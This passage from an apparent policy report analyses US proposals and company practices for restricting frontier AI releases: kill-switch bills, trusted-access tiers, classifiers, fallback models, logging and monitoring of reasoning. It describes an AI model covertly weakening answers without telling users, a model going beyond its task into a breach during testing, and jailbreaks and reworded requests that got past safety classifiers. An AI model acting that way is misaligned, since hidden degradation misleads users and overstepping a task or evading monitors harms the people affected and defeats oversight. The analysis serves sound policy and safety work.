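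Anthropic opposes requirements to build a switch that turns off an entire model. In a letter of 15 October to California's governor, reported by CNA, it said disabling one problematic agent or cutting off one customer would be more effective. The bill partly addresses this objection, because orders would have to be proportionate and could begin by blocking accounts or disabling a single capability. The main disagreement is whether a company must also be able to shut down everything if those steps fail.

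In the same letter, Anthropic proposed letting the government ask a court to block a model when a review finds that it poses a serious risk. The company's earlier draft bill set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A bipartisan group of senators has discussed a stronger power. According to CNA, the government could block a release itself, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

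These two proposals differ in who has to go to court. Under the Senate draft, a blocked model could stay off the market while the company sued, unless a judge intervened. Under Anthropic's proposal, the government would have to persuade a judge before it could block a model, and the company might release the model in the meantime unless the judge acted quickly.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would go furthest towards licensing. Under the proposal, which is modelled on the oversight of national banks, an AI company would need a charter to operate and would have to renew it every ten years (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). High-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government testing facilities before release. The framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear which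 companies would need a charter.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk, before or after release | Introduced in July; Trahan was rewriting it in November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | After an incident | In a House committee on 26 November |
| Senate draft | The government, subject to challenge in court | Before release | No progress by 28 October |
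| Anthropic's proposal | A court, at the government's request | After a review finds a serious risk | Sent to California's governor in October |
| National AI Charter Act | A federal authority | Before release, for every high-risk system | A framework, with no bill introduced by 28 November |

Of these proposals, only Jayapal's would routinely require a developer to obtain approval. A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of "superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

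Congress also has to decide how much power to leave to the states. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would not override stronger state laws, but the full text had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

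The technology industry wants one national standard. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objects to an earlier proposal to override state laws for three years, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Lieu wants a vote on his bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, because bills that haven't passed by then will have to start again. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Their Senate majority will still be short of the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto whatever passes. In September he dismissed AI leaders' calls for a slowdown and called the claim that AI will destroy the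 world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

### The argument over mandatory approval

Third Way, a centre-left think tank, favours mandatory vetting. The best argument for it is that some releases cannot be undone. An emergency order can come too late if a developer has published the weights, or if an attacker has already used a hosted model to break into a hospital's computers. Voluntary review also does not cover developers that decline to take part, and the least careful may have the most reason to decline.

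The main objection is that vetting works only if the vetter can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. As Carpenter and Ezell warned, tests can miss harms nobody has imagined. An agency as poorly funded and unstable as the government's testing centre might let dangerous models through or delay useful ones that defenders need. Jayapal's framework would pay for oversight with charter fees, so lack of money is probably easier to fix than unreliable tests, which more money alone would not solve.

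The Center for American Progress and Anthropic both want Congress to define the government's power and give the courts a role. Involving the courts would force officials to justify a restriction to someone outside the executive branch. A judge could have demanded the technical details that Anthropic says were missing from the June directive. A narrow power would also not apply to most releases, which matters if officials are tempted to favour some companies over others.

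But judges may struggle to assess classified evidence about a technical danger within days, and a court can act only if someone has noticed the danger. Anthropic's proposal therefore depends on a competent review before release, even though it would not require the government to approve every model. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in making the government prove its case first. That is a reason to ask who would carry out the review and what would happen to the model while the court decided, though not a reason to dismiss the idea.

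The Cato Institute opposes pre-approval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, makes a related case against the kill switch bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He expects companies to do only what a government standard requires, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. He also thinks officials are more likely to misuse a shutdown power than to stop a cyberattack with it. Reason adds that years of approvals and paperwork helped prevent the United States from developing a commercial drone industry.

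The danger of misuse is real, since the government stopped Fable 5 without publicly explaining its evidence. But it did so without a licensing law, so refusing to pass one does not keep the government out of release decisions. Officials would still use powers that Congress wrote for other purposes, with fewer rules. Anthropic's policy change in February also weakens Thierer's point about competition, because competition was a reason Anthropic relaxed a safety commitment.

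### The First Amendment

Opponents of pre-approval can also argue that it violates the constitutional right to free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require official permission before publishing. A federal appeals court ruled in Bernstein v. Department of Justice (1999) that the source code of encryption software was speech and that the export licensing rules for it were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent, but the dispute concerned the same export regulations that Commerce administers today. A developer could argue that model weights are also a form of code, and that users have a right to receive the information a model produces.

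The government could reply that it is regulating what the software does. Another appeals court accepted in Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001) that computer code could be speech, but upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs because the order targeted the program's function, not any idea it expressed. A limit on a model's ability to break into computers resembles that order more than a limit on its answers about politics does. The argument is harder to make for limits on biology, where the dangerous output may simply be information.

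Neither case involved an AI model, so it is uncertain how a court would treat a release licence. The design of the law would probably matter. In Freedman v. Maryland, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required that the censor bear the burden of proof, that any restraint before a court ruling be brief, and that the courts decide promptly. The FRONTIER Act has similar protections, because its orders expire and the secretary has to justify them. A law with a secret standard and no appeal would be much harder to defend.

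### The White House Accord

The Accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September 2026 avoids these legal problems by being voluntary. On 3 December, besides setting the deadlines for hiring auditors and adopting minimum standards, the companies and the administration agreed on further steps, which CNA reported:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety. The companies are also to announce how they will introduce controls that stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways.
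- By 31 January 2027, each company will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The Accord's main advantage is speed, since the companies can start without waiting for Congress. An external auditor might also notice a weakness that the developer had missed or preferred to ignore. But the commitments that CNA lists do not let the auditor or the board committee block a release, and the government has no legal means of enforcing them, so the decision remains with the developer.

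Existing law might allow a stronger voluntary arrangement. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims over actions they take to carry out an agreement approved by the president. *Existing Authorities* suggests that developers could use this protection to adopt shared safety standards, or to agree on a pause or a slower pace for larger training runs. It calls the possible result a voluntary "pseudo-licensing regime". A company that declined to join would remain free to release its models.

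## Separating safety restrictions from the aims of the release

Anyone with the power to set conditions can use it for purposes other than safety. An approver should therefore write down the purpose of the release and of each restriction before discussing terms with anyone. Once negotiations begin, either side may find it convenient to call a limit a safety measure when it mainly protects a market or puts pressure on a company.

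### Missions and constraints

System safety engineering, which deals with accidents in complex systems such as spacecraft, offers a way to separate safety restrictions from the aims of a release. In *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, distinguishes a system's goals from its constraints, which limit how the system can achieve those goals. For example, an airliner's goal is to take passengers to their destination, and one of its constraints is to keep a minimum distance from other aircraft.

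An airliner that flies too close to other aircraft breaks the constraint, but it can still meet the goal of delivering its passengers on time. One that never leaves the hangar meets the constraint but fails the goal, because it carries no passengers. An engineer therefore has to check the goal and the constraint separately.

Leveson counts the loss of a mission as an accident, along with deaths, property damage and pollution. *Introduction to System Safety* (2013), an article in NASA's ASK Magazine, uses a similarly broad definition. By this definition, a restriction that stops a model from serving its purpose causes a loss even if nobody gets hurt, so the approver has to weigh that loss against the harm the restriction prevents. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper on system safety, argues that deciding how much risk to accept for the sake of other goals goes beyond engineering. Testers can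 estimate both losses, but the approver is responsible for the choice.

The effect of a safety restriction depends on the aim of the release, as Anthropic's two June models show. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without falling back to a weaker model, so blocking hacking requests did not affect most general work. The same block would have defeated the purpose of Mythos 5, which was meant for defenders.

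A useful aim specifies the users, the task and the result. Anthropic described the launch as a step towards bringing advanced AI to as many people as possible, as quickly and safely as it could, but almost any restricted release would satisfy that. A better aim is "Maintainers of widely used software can find and repair serious flaws in their own code", because a release can clearly fail to achieve it.

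Leveson's chapter *Integrating Safety into System Engineering* gives a practical reason for putting this separation in writing. Thousands of people may build and operate a complex system, and they use written specifications to coordinate their work. An engineer who adjusts a classifier months after an approval may never have spoken to the people who negotiated it.

### Limits that serve another purpose

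Some limits neither prevent a specified harm nor help the release achieve its aim. A developer may want to stop competitors from learning from its product. A government may want its own companies to have a technology before foreign ones do, or may restrict a firm's product to gain leverage over the firm. Officials may also want to be able to deny their involvement, as U.S. officials did when planning the Bay of Pigs invasion.

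Some of these purposes can be legitimate, but the approver should record them as what they are. Evidence about cyberattacks cannot justify protecting a company's market share, and a commercial limit that everyone calls a safety measure may survive long after the danger has passed. Three questions help to tell the difference:

- Can the approver name the harm and the path from the model to that harm? The restriction should block the path somewhere.
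- Would the limit end if the harm were gone? If it would remain, it serves another purpose at least in part.
- Do equally capable models face the same limit? If they don't, the approver should be able to point to a relevant difference between the models or their safeguards.

A poorly designed safety restriction does not prove that whoever imposed it had a bad motive. An official in a hurry may choose a crude restriction to address a real danger, and a developer can restrict only its own models, even if others pose the same danger.

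### The bar on foreign nationals

The Commerce Department cited national security when it barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The likely harm is that someone bypasses Fable 5's safeguards and uses the underlying model to attack computer systems. But the restriction was poorly matched to that risk, since it did not apply to Americans and did apply to citizens of allied countries, while Anthropic was already keeping out foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

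Officials may have wanted the models offline for everyone and used the legal power they had. They spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model before sending the letter. Transformer argues that they chose export controls knowing Anthropic could comply only by shutting off access altogether.

It is less clear what would have ended the bar. Transformer cites an official who said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within weeks. But when the controls ended, Anthropic pointed to its new classifier, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported. A better classifier does not make government systems more secure, and "US interests" could include national advantage as well as safety.

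An official told Axios that other models posed no comparable threat because none surpassed the level Mythos had set, and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration. The rule is even-handed in principle. Anthropic's finding that weaker models could reproduce the Amazon results casts doubt on whether the reported bypass exposed the model's overall ability. But the finding doesn't contradict the official, who was talking about that overall ability and not the bypass. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report, thought the government's response didn't fit what the report contained.

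Critics suspected that the administration wanted leverage over a company it disliked. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the warning seriously and moved to fix or pause the model. This account could mean officials were punishing Anthropic for defiance, but a developer's failure to act on a warning is also a legitimate safety concern.

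### Customer-by-customer approval

OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 dealt more directly with the danger, because US officials were worried about cybersecurity and limiting the model to known customers makes it harder for attackers to get access. Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reported that OpenAI executives said they sent the government a list and received feedback, but could not share details of how the government approved customers.

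A White House official later denied that the government had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The denial makes the restriction hard to assess, because no official has to defend the criteria for accepting or rejecting a customer.

*ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the restriction ended after technical testing and talks with OpenAI. That fits a safety purpose, though officials did not publish the result they required. The treatment of other models is mixed evidence. Mythos 5 also returned only for approved organisations, but Fable 5 returned to the public eight days before GPT-5.6 reached it. The strength of Fable 5's safeguards may explain the difference, but outsiders cannot check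 this because no comparison has been published.

The Center for American Progress saw the earlier action against Anthropic as an implicit threat, which would make the preview partly a result of pressure. A source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) gave slight evidence against this, saying that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models.

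### Fable 5's limits on AI development

Anthropic also restricted Fable 5 for reasons unrelated to hacking or biology. Classifiers screen for requests to help develop frontier language models, such as work on training systems or AI chip design. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic said it worried about speeding up AI development, and especially about helping developers who lacked matching safeguards, but was uncertain how severe the risk was.

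At launch, users could not see this restriction. According to the original wording, which Willison (2026) preserved, Fable 5 would stay in use but give less effective help, through methods such as modifying the user's prompt or steering the model internally. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After a strong backlash, it apologised and replaced the hidden restriction with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. Hiding the restriction was a practical problem as well as an ethical one, because users who don't know that a safeguard has weakened an answer cannot report a false positive.

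Many critics thought the restriction protected Anthropic's business, and one heading in the system card refers to the measures as "competitive use safeguards". Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, said the restriction strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, accepted the cybersecurity and biology filters as intellectually consistent but considered this restriction damaging.

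For harm to occur, a developer would have to get useful help from Fable 5, then build a dangerous model sooner as a result, and then release it without adequate protection. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that it wasn't obvious whether faster AI development increased or reduced risk overall. It would leave less time for safety research, for example, but might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. Still, the report shows that Anthropic was concerned about faster development months before it launched Fable 5, which is some evidence that the company did not invent the concern to justify the restriction.

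If the danger comes from developers without matching safeguards, a developer with good ones should be able to get an exemption. The trusted-access programmes that Anthropic announced at launch covered cybersecurity and biology, but not AI development. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else's. Anthropic could reply that it has safeguards its rivals lack, but that would justify restricting only rivals without comparable safeguards. The restriction probably serves both safety and commercial purposes, and an approver should record both.

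### The limit on copying

Fable 5 also blocks suspected distillation, which means using large numbers of a model's answers to train another model. Anthropic said it had found large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities into competing models in authoritarian countries, whose developers might release them without appropriate safeguards.

This limit is more clearly connected to preventing harm. Anthropic could not apply its classifiers or account bans to a copied model, just as it could not apply them to a downloaded one, so successful copying could undermine the other restrictions on Fable 5.

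But the limit would probably remain if the danger disappeared. Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to build competing models, however safe those models might be, and the company was already trying to prevent distillation of its earlier, less capable models. The blogger mkotlikov, in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, sees a commercial motive and complains that Anthropic trained its own models on the open internet, then treated people who trained on its outputs as thieves. That criticism may be fair, but it doesn't make an unprotected copy any less dangerous. An approver could require protection against large-scale copying as a safety condition and leave the general ban on competing products to Anthropic's contracts.

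### A head start for defenders

Sometimes a restriction is how a release achieves its aim. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure. This gave defenders time to find flaws, write fixes and get users to install them before attackers could use the model to search for the same flaws.

The argument depends on defenders using the time well and on attackers lacking an equivalent model. Suppose defenders need five weeks to repair the most serious flaws, and attackers will probably have an equally capable model in eight. A five-week delay is useful, but three more weeks add much less. If attackers instead get such a model after three weeks, further delay no longer keeps the ability from them and leaves defenders outside the partner group at a disadvantage.

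The head start therefore ends when defenders finish the planned repairs or when attackers can get similar help elsewhere, whichever comes first. Published weights, a rival's release, theft or distillation could each give attackers that help sooner. The approver should define the repairs in advance, because new software keeps introducing new flaws and partners could otherwise always ask for more time. Partners also have a commercial reason to want longer exclusive access.

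Safeguards can extend the partners' advantage in security without delaying the whole release. In April, Anthropic said it hoped to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Fable 5 gave the public a model at that level for work outside security, and the partners could keep their advantage as long as the classifiers remained effective and no equivalent model became available.

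### A record for one restriction

The entries below show how an approver might record a restriction, using the classifier that Anthropic added after the Amazon report as an example. Most come from Anthropic's account, but the condition for lifting the restriction is a suggestion, because Anthropic said only that it would keep refining the classifier.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Harm | An attacker uses Fable 5 to find and exploit flaws in other people's software. |
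| Mechanism | The attacker asks the model to read code and fix its flaws, which gets past the original safeguards. The new classifier detects the technique and sends the request to Opus 4.8. |
| Aim affected | Helping programmers write and repair software. The classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. |
| Evidence | The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. But weaker models, including Opus 4.8, found the same flaws and reproduced the one exploit. |
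| Condition for lifting | Outside testers find that, without the classifier, the technique gives no more help with difficult flaws than Opus 4.8 gives. |

The entry for evidence shows a weakness in the restriction, because the model that receives the blocked requests could already do everything in the Amazon report. The classifier is useful only if the technique would also have drawn out Fable 5's greater ability on harder problems. An approver should ask for a test of whether it would have before accepting the burden on programmers as permanent.

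## Choosing the restrictions

Once an approver has written down the harm and the aim, it must choose a restriction that fits both. The developer of a hosted model can limit who uses it, which requests it answers, which tools it can use, how many people it reaches and how long they have access. The developer can also log what users do. Most releases combine several of these measures.

| What the approver limits | Harm it addresses | Useful work it costs | How it fails |
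|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use the model | Misuse by strangers | Work by honest people who cannot prove their credentials | An approved user is malicious, or someone steals an approved account |
| Which requests it answers | Help with specified dangerous tasks | Harmless work that resembles those tasks | A jailbreak gets past the safeguards |
| Which tools it may operate | Direct damage to outside systems | Long tasks that the model would finish by itself | The user supplies other tools or carries out the steps by hand |
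| How many users it reaches | Leaks, and misuse too widespread to monitor | Work by qualified people beyond the cap | One bad account does the damage |
| How long access lasts | Use of stolen credentials, and access that outlives its purpose | Time spent on renewals | Renewal becomes automatic |
| How much the developer logs | Attacks spread over many requests | Confidential work | The harm happens before anyone reads the log |

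### Limits on requests

Restricting requests lets a developer sell a model to the public while withholding particular abilities. Anthropic does this for Fable 5 mainly through safety classifiers, which it trains from written rules that it calls a constitution. For the August 2026 update to the biology classifier, staff rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then used the rules to create new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use research but flagged fewer ordinary questions. Someone who wants help interpreting a blood test should now usually get an answer from Fable 5, but a request to design a molecule still goes to a weaker model.

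No classifier sorts requests perfectly. In computer security, a request for help with an ordinary bug is clearly harmless, and a request to build a chain of exploits is clearly dangerous. Finding vulnerabilities falls in between, because defenders and attackers both do it. If Anthropic blocked only the clearly dangerous requests, even a small classification error could let one through. Anthropic therefore set Fable 5's original classifiers to also block the ambiguous requests and a band of probably harmless ones. It calls this band the safety margin.

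The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak gets only requests inside the margin or just beyond it past the classifier, so the user gains little that is dangerous. At the end of June, Anthropic judged that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then was minor, though it was assessing its own product.

A wide margin can make up for an imprecise classifier and let the developer release the model sooner. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, and estimated that waiting for much better biology safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. But a wide margin also inconveniences honest users. Joseph Perla, a company founder whose users work with Claude, said they wanted to rely on it less, partly because of these interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

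An approver can reasonably accept a wide safety margin at launch if the developer has a plan for narrowing it. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes one case of this narrowing, which came with a new version of the model in September. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them. Requests for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) and for scanning compiled programs for flaws still go to an Opus model. Anthropic expected programmers to see about 60% fewer interventions per session.

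After a fallback in one of Anthropic's apps, the conversation continues on the Opus model unless the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another block, because the original request may still be in the conversation. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can reword the message or send it to a weaker model.

Customers who use the API have to set up fallback themselves, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Until they do, a blocked request returns a technically successful response with a code showing why the model stopped, so a program that doesn't check the code could mistake a block for a finished answer. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge applies to blocks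 for biology, distillation and AI development, where Anthropic says false positives are rarest, but a biologist still has to pay for a legitimate request that the classifier blocks by mistake.

Fallback disrupts users less than a refusal, but it protects the public only if the second model lacks the dangerous ability or has strong safeguards of its own. That can stop being true as the second model improves. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 67.6% on a cybersecurity test, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. The approver should name both models, because an approval that names only the main one would let the developer switch to a much stronger fallback without asking anyone.

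OpenAI also restricts some accounts more than others. Its newest models refuse a broader range of risky security requests from accounts that it rates as higher risk, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). This spares most users the strictest limits, but an honest user whom OpenAI wrongly flags gets a less useful model.

### Limits on users

A hospital's security team and a criminal gang may ask for the same exploit, and a classifier that checks only the request cannot distinguish between them. Trusted access addresses this by vetting people and loosening the safeguards for those who pass.

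Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) gave an early account of the reasoning behind such schemes. A developer that hosts its model has to restrict how people use it and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the model. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, applies similar reasoning to computer security under the name "differential access". It describes policies ranging from promoting access to low-risk abilities to denying access to the riskiest by default. Defenders get priority even under the strictest policy, so that they can prepare for attackers who obtain similar abilities.

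Project Glasswing was close to the strict end of that range. Anthropic selected the first partners itself and later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. When it launched Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic said it also wanted a programme that security organisations could apply to more systematically.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program now does this. It began with one level of access to weaker models, and since 6 October it has had three levels that include Mythos models (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*). OpenAI started a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. It first offered identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a few partner organisations, then added higher tiers with a model trained for security work. OpenAI now runs the scheme as Daybreak, with a Blue tier for defence and a Red tier for authorised attacks.

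| Tier | What it is for | Who may apply | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations, with up to 75 users each | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations, with up to 25 users each | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government |
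| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, checking fixes | Organisations, and adults on eligible paid plans | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Businesses and other organisations | OpenAI |

Anthropic asks for more evidence for riskier access. An individual who wants Defense Access shows a government identity document, while a penetration-testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs proof of its professional standing, such as a testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof can qualify if its business registration is at least a year old, it has two certified testers and it can supply a recent report or client reference. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions.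 It has not set a target time for Specialized Access.

This evidence shows who the applicants are and whether they are competent, but it is a weaker guide to what they intend to do. Anthropic also relies partly on their word, since organisations attest to their own background checks and network controls. It can check some other requirements directly. For example, a workspace in its API console stays inactive until its settings for access keys meet the rules.

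Approved users can also let others in, deliberately or not. A blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), reports that members of an online chat group found the restricted Mythos model by using a contractor's access and guessing the model's web address from Anthropic's naming habits. The post is weak evidence, but the risk is plausible, and stricter rules on sign-in and company-controlled devices would reduce it.

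Vetting also excludes some people who have good reasons to use the model. Independent researchers can get Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, but they can't apply for the tiers that cover exploit development, however skilled they are. A new security firm with no accreditation or track record has the same problem. Neither company's scheme is open to users on free plans.

The rules on client work may exclude even more. A rural hospital or small water utility may have no security team to vet, so it would benefit mainly through an outside firm. Anthropic requires separate approval before a firm uses the programme's access for clients, and it doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model directly. OpenAI forbids customer-facing use under ordinary Daybreak approval, but its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a separate programme in which approved partners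 can build the models into security products and services. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* reports that the company also offered free credits, Daybreak access and technical help to states and utilities affected by attacks on American water systems. If a release is meant to protect small institutions, an approver should examine these indirect routes as closely as the rules for direct access.

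Access can also depend on nationality. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of US organisations could use it. The company said it was coordinating with the US government to add more domestic and international partners. The restriction left foreign defenders waiting, although attackers can exploit the same software flaws in any country.

For biology, Anthropic created the Life Sciences Verification Program in partnership with the US government, which also helped enrol the first participants. The programme, which was taking applications by mid-November, gives professional researchers a Mythos model with biology safeguards designed for their work. Each of Anthropic's two programmes loosens safeguards only in its own field, so the biology safeguards still apply to security firms and the hacking safeguards still apply to drug researchers. Separate permissions reduce the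 damage that one dishonest or careless user can do, with little inconvenience to people who work in a single field.

### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used several of these limits when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, it had announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can either build working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

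Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* reports that the version of GPT-6 Astra for ordinary customers could review code for security and repair flaws but would not create proof-of-concept exploits. Defenders use such exploits, which show that a flaw is real, to decide what to fix first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that users on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan got no access, though the cost of running the model may explain that equally well as safety.

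OpenAI first gave Astra's advanced security functions to a small group of testers and said that access through Daybreak Blue would follow. In late November, Blue customers were still waiting. Astra refused fewer requests from approved Red customers, but Blue customers had the same safeguards as the public. A Blue team could use Astra with those safeguards or switch to another model, such as GPT-6 Sol, that refused fewer of the team's requests. OpenAI said it was working on extending the looser version of Astra to Blue.

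The delay also affects how an approver should read OpenAI's test results. The exploit-development scores that the company published on 1 September came from Astra with Daybreak Blue access, not from the default version. Before treating such scores as evidence that defenders benefit, an approver should find out which defenders can use the version that was tested.

### Limits on tools, numbers and time

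OpenAI describes the danger Astra poses when it has "the right tools and access". If a model can only write text, someone else has to run its code. A developer can deny a model internet access, stop it from running programs, or require a person to confirm each action. These limits slow attackers, but they also prevent the model from testing its own repairs.

The developer directly controls only the tools on its own platform. API customers can connect the model to their own software, so a limit on tools has to extend to their systems. Anthropic requires organisations with Red Team Access to control outbound network connections, and OpenAI accepts API requests for its specialised GPT-6 Cyber model only from approved network addresses. OpenAI also leaves Daybreak off by default, so an approved programmer can do routine work under standard safeguards and reduce those safeguards only when a task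 requires it.

A cap on users makes a release easier to supervise. Anthropic counts every administrator towards its limits of 75 and 25, and if an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. But a cap on users doesn't limit how much they use the model, because one person can run many copies at once. If the harm grows with use, the approver should also limit the number of requests or the computing power.

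Time limits can apply to credentials or to the permission itself. Under Defense Access, the keys that let software use the model must expire within seven days, which limits how long a thief could use a stolen one. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer allow such keys in that tier. OpenAI gave individual Daybreak users until 1 October to adopt physical security keys or lose access.

Under Anthropic's rules for the programme, approvals do not expire, although the company can narrow or withdraw them if it sees activity that violates its policies. An organisation that no longer does the work it described could therefore keep its access for years without breaking a rule. A renewal date would make someone check whether the original reason for access still applied.

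### Logging

Some attacks are visible only across many requests. A user might ask for each part of a dangerous task separately, or try hundreds of small variations until one gets past the classifier. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos-class models for 30 days by default to detect such patterns and find false positives, then deletes it in almost all cases. It promises not to train models on this data and records all human access to it. OpenAI said in its GPT-5.6 preview that it reviews related conversations when its systems flag an account, because the same technical question can look innocent or suspicious depending on context.

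Logging doesn't block any request, so its main drawback is the loss of privacy. A law firm or hospital may be unable to let an outside company store its data. Anthropic plans to address this with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would store the data on computers the customer controls and run automated checks there. By default, the customer would also do any human review. This could work well against a dishonest employee, but it is less reassuring if the whole organisation is dishonest.

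Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Anthropic's models without Anthropic keeping their data. The exemption protects legitimate confidential work but removes evidence that investigators might need. An approver who counts logging as a safeguard should ask how much use falls under the exemption. Even complete logs can't prevent an attack that succeeds before anyone notices the pattern, so logging is better at ending repeated misuse than at preventing a single severe incident.

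### When the model exceeds its instructions

Vetting users addresses deliberate misuse but does little about misalignment, in which the model does something nobody asked for. An honest engineer with every required certificate could ask a model to test one system, and the model might go on to attack another. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters at Astra's launch that a model can pursue a goal very well and still "act in ways that go against what the person intended".

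OpenAI treats misuse and misalignment as separate routes to severe harm. Misalignment can also cause damage before release, during training and testing. OpenAI trained Astra to respect the limits of its task, which are hard to specify because people observe many limits that nobody states. Saachi Jain, who oversees safety at OpenAI, said much of the work was training the model to understand them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*.

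OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's external work with tools. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop a task automatically. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then review the action before the model continues, but through the API the task simply stops. The monitor can interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks that have little to do with security. It also depends partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

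Some restrictions help prevent both misuse by users and a model going beyond its task. Network controls can contain a model as well as its user, and a classifier that blocks exploits may work whether or not a person asked for one. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test. Trusted access removes some of those safeguards for approved users. A vetted customer may be less likely to misuse the model but may also have less protection if the model goes beyond its task, so the approver should consider tighter limits on tools wherever it loosens the limits on requests.

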